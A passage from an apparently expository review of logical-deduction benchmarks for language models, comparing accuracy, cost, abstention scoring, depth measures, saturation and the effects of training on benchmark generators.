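| No logic terms | 54.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 67.4% |

The ranking of the two smallest models depends on the prompting method. GPT-4o-mini beats Llama3-8B by 13 points with few-shot prompting but loses by six with chain of thought. GPT-4o's scores vary by almost 18 points, and its best is close to o1's 72.9%. Llama3-8B scores 19 points lower with tree of thought than with chain of thought. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the models failed to break the problem into coherent steps.

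Small differences in this table don't mean much. All 12 scores in the last three rows match a whole number of correct answers out of 350, so those methods probably ran on the smaller set, while those in the first three rows used all 1,050 items. Tree of thought also had help from the answer key, because its step limit was the item's proof size plus two.

Chen and colleagues report only chain-of-thought results for the reasoning models because, they say, these models don't need special prompts. That is plausible, but readers can't confirm it from the table. A model's score with its best prompt is a reasonable measure of what it can do, but a fair ranking requires an equally thorough search for each model's best prompt.

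### Accuracy and cost on QMFOLBench

Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested every model on all 2,880 items of QMFOLBench, which uses monadic first-order logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 97.4%. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored about 92% and 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking 76.2%, Qwen3-32B 63.5% and GPT-5.4 without reasoning 60.3%.

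Gemini leads GPT-5.4 by only 1.6 points, but the lead is probably real. Gemini made about 28 errors and GPT-5.4 about 75. Even if they never failed on the same item, which is the least favorable case for Gemini, a split of 75 to 28 would have a p-value below 0.00001. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because many items share a logical structure.

GPT-5.4 used far less computation than Gemini, though, averaging 2,732 tokens and 57 seconds per item, while Gemini averaged 12,468 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B used the most tokens, 14,990, and took 217 seconds, while DeepSeek in thinking mode took 233 seconds. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 offers the best balance between accuracy and computation. It may well be the better choice for labeling thousands of problems, since it is right 97% of the time and uses less than a quarter of Gemini's tokens.

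Cost also limits what researchers can measure. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.26 per JustLogic question, or roughly $270 for the whole test set, while Llama3-8B cost $0.0003 per question. Running the whole test set on GPT-5.5 with six different prompts would cost more than $1,600.

### When Unknown is never right

He, Rong and colleagues (2025) introduced LogicTree in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* to test and train models. It is a propositional benchmark that uses the same seven argument forms as JustLogic. The correct answer is always True or False. Models may also answer Unknown, but this counts as an abstention and earns no credit for accuracy. He, Rong and colleagues left out undecided items because they thought a third label inflates scores by encouraging models to default to it.

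He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-235B averaged 53%, DeepSeek R1 44%, o4-mini 26%, GPT-4o 22% and o3-mini 18%. They had expected o4-mini to do much better than GPT-4o, and they attribute its low score to overthinking and too many Unknown answers. When o4-mini answered True or False, it was right much more often than the other models.

It is hard to tell from o4-mini's answers whether it "overthinks". The prompt tells models to choose Unknown if they can't determine the truth value, so a cautious model that complies will score lower than one that guesses. To allow for this, He and colleagues also report a score that combines how often a model commits to an answer with how often those answers are right, giving more weight to being right. o4-mini does well on that measure.

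A model that answers Unknown whenever it gets stuck gains accuracy on JustLogic, where about a third of the items are Uncertain, but gains nothing on LogicTree. So readers cannot tell from either accuracy figure alone which model is better at finding proofs.

LogicTree also presents each logical structure in five wordings, so models can be scored more strictly by the share of structures for which they get all five right. DeepSeek R1's score drops from 44% to 22% on this stricter measure. At depth 1, R1 got 85% of items right and all five versions right for 70% of structures. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be only 44%, so its failures cluster on particular structures. Five wordings of one problem therefore provide less evidence than five different problems, as do QMFOLBench's repeated structures.

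### Why there is no common scale of depth

A score at "depth 8" or "depth 20" can't be carried from one benchmark to another, as these results show:

| Test | What the number counts | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustLogic, sizes 8–11 | Argument forms in the whole proof | DeepSeek R1 | 65% |
| LogicTree, depth 8 | Levels of nested argument | DeepSeek R1 | 7% |
| PROLONG, depth 20 | Rules on the longest path | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
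| Logic Chain Breaking Point, length 128 | Modus ponens steps in one chain | Mistral 7B | 100% |

DeepSeek R1's scores in the first two rows can't be compared directly as measures of its reasoning, because LogicTree and JustLogic ask different numbers of questions per problem. LogicTree's hardest problems contain up to seven sub-questions about intermediate conclusions. Its training reward gives full marks only if every answer is right, and the near-zero scores at depth 8 suggest that its accuracy is scored the same way. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of seven questions correctly would get all seven right only 21% of the time, and a guesser would do so less than 1% of the time. JustLogic asks one question per problem, which a guesser gets right a third of the time.

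The last row comes from *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026), which tested 16 open-weight models on chains of up to 128 "if" statements. Most stayed at or near 100% accuracy. These chain lengths aren't comparable to PROLONG's depths, because PROLONG's proofs branch. A PROLONG proof of depth 20 involves thousands of goals, while an unbranched chain of length 128 has 128 steps. The results therefore don't show that Mistral 7B, a small model, can reason six times as deeply as GPT-5.5.

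A bigger problem with the 100% is that the correct answer to every plain chain is True, so a model that always answers True gets a perfect score. Islam and colleagues also tested contradictory premises, for which their scoring requires the answer "Indeterminate". All seven models without special reasoning training scored between 0% and 0.3% on these items, usually by answering True. Some of those models made mistakes when the chain was surrounded by many irrelevant rules, so they weren't simply repeating one word. But the test can't show how much of their perfect score came from following the chain.

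Converting depths between the two tests would require a common unit, such as the shortest proof in an agreed set of rules, as well as the same number of questions, the same answer options and a similar amount of text. It is easier to run the same models on both tests and compare how they rank. DeepSeek R1 scores higher than GPT-4o on both, with 80.9% against 65.6% on JustLogic and 44% against 22% on LogicTree.

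### When a test stops being useful

The best JustLogic score rose from 65.6% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 88.8% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Chen and colleagues describe this as progress in deduction rather than saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to separate the best models. Progress can itself lead to saturation, but JustLogic isn't saturated yet, since GPT-5.5 still gets about 118 of its 1,050 items wrong.

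Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 28 QMFOLBench items wrong, about 1% of the total. The automatic check on the labels can miss faulty items, and if 1% of the items were faulty, that would be 29, about as many as Gemini got wrong. Its 28 errors are few enough to check by hand, and someone should do so before using the benchmark to rank stronger models.

Raising the depth makes sense when models solve the smaller items and mostly fail on the largest, but it may add less difficulty than expected. Moving from proof sizes 6–7 to 8–11 lowered DeepSeek R1's score by only three points and GPT-4o's by about four. Raising the depth also does little to make Uncertain items harder if their queries can be recognized as Uncertain without any proof. If models already answer those items correctly, the designer has to change how the items are built.

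Testing models on newly generated items can show whether they have memorized the old ones. If GPT-5.5 were tested on 1,050 new items, chance could move its score by about 2.7 points in either direction, so a clearly larger drop would suggest it had memorized some of the originals.

Another option is to rewrite the easy items, as the evaluation project LLMEval does for its benchmark LLMEval-Logic. AI agents take items that models mostly answer correctly and add branches, distractors or counterfactual variants. Each new version must pass a review and a verification step. The hard set has 154 items with 766 sub-questions. Rewriting keeps a test difficult, but the items will be biased against any ranked models that were used to select them.

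Stricter scoring can also separate models with the same average score. On LogicTree, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both average 33%, but Gemini gets all five wordings right for 18% of the structures and Qwen3-4B for 10%. Before retiring a deduction benchmark, its designers could likewise count an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every repeated run and every rewording. Retiring the benchmark is the right choice when the remaining errors come mostly from faulty labels, or when the leading models no longer differ under stricter scoring. It can still be useful for smaller models.

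As of early December 2026, the published JustLogic, QMFOLBench and LogicTree results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether the latest models have saturated JustLogic.

### Training on the generator

If a developer trains a model on the output of a public generator such as JustLogic's, testing it on new items from that generator doesn't help, because they have the same sentence templates, argument forms and mix of answers.

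Training a model on one benchmark's items can raise its score on that benchmark much more than on other logic benchmarks. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B on LogicTree items with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After 400 training steps, its accuracy on held-out LogicTree items had risen from 13% to 60%, higher than that of Qwen3-235B, a model more than 30 times its size. It improved only from 41.0% to 45.0% on ProntoQA and from 30.9% to 33.4% on ZebraLogic.

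The 47-point gain may be real. The model may have learned to apply the seven argument forms reliably to sentences in LogicTree's style, and the other benchmarks use different kinds of problems. But someone who saw only the LogicTree ranking would greatly overestimate how much the model's deduction had improved overall.

Some generators are designed for both training and evaluation. *SLR* (2025) produces tasks in which a model must infer a rule from examples, along with a program that checks the answer and can supply the reward for training. This is useful for developers, but it makes a score hard to interpret unless they disclose what they trained on. An evaluator can keep part of the generator private, such as its templates and some of its argument forms, and report scores on the public and private versions separately. A model that has learned patterns specific to the public version should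 do noticeably worse on the private one.
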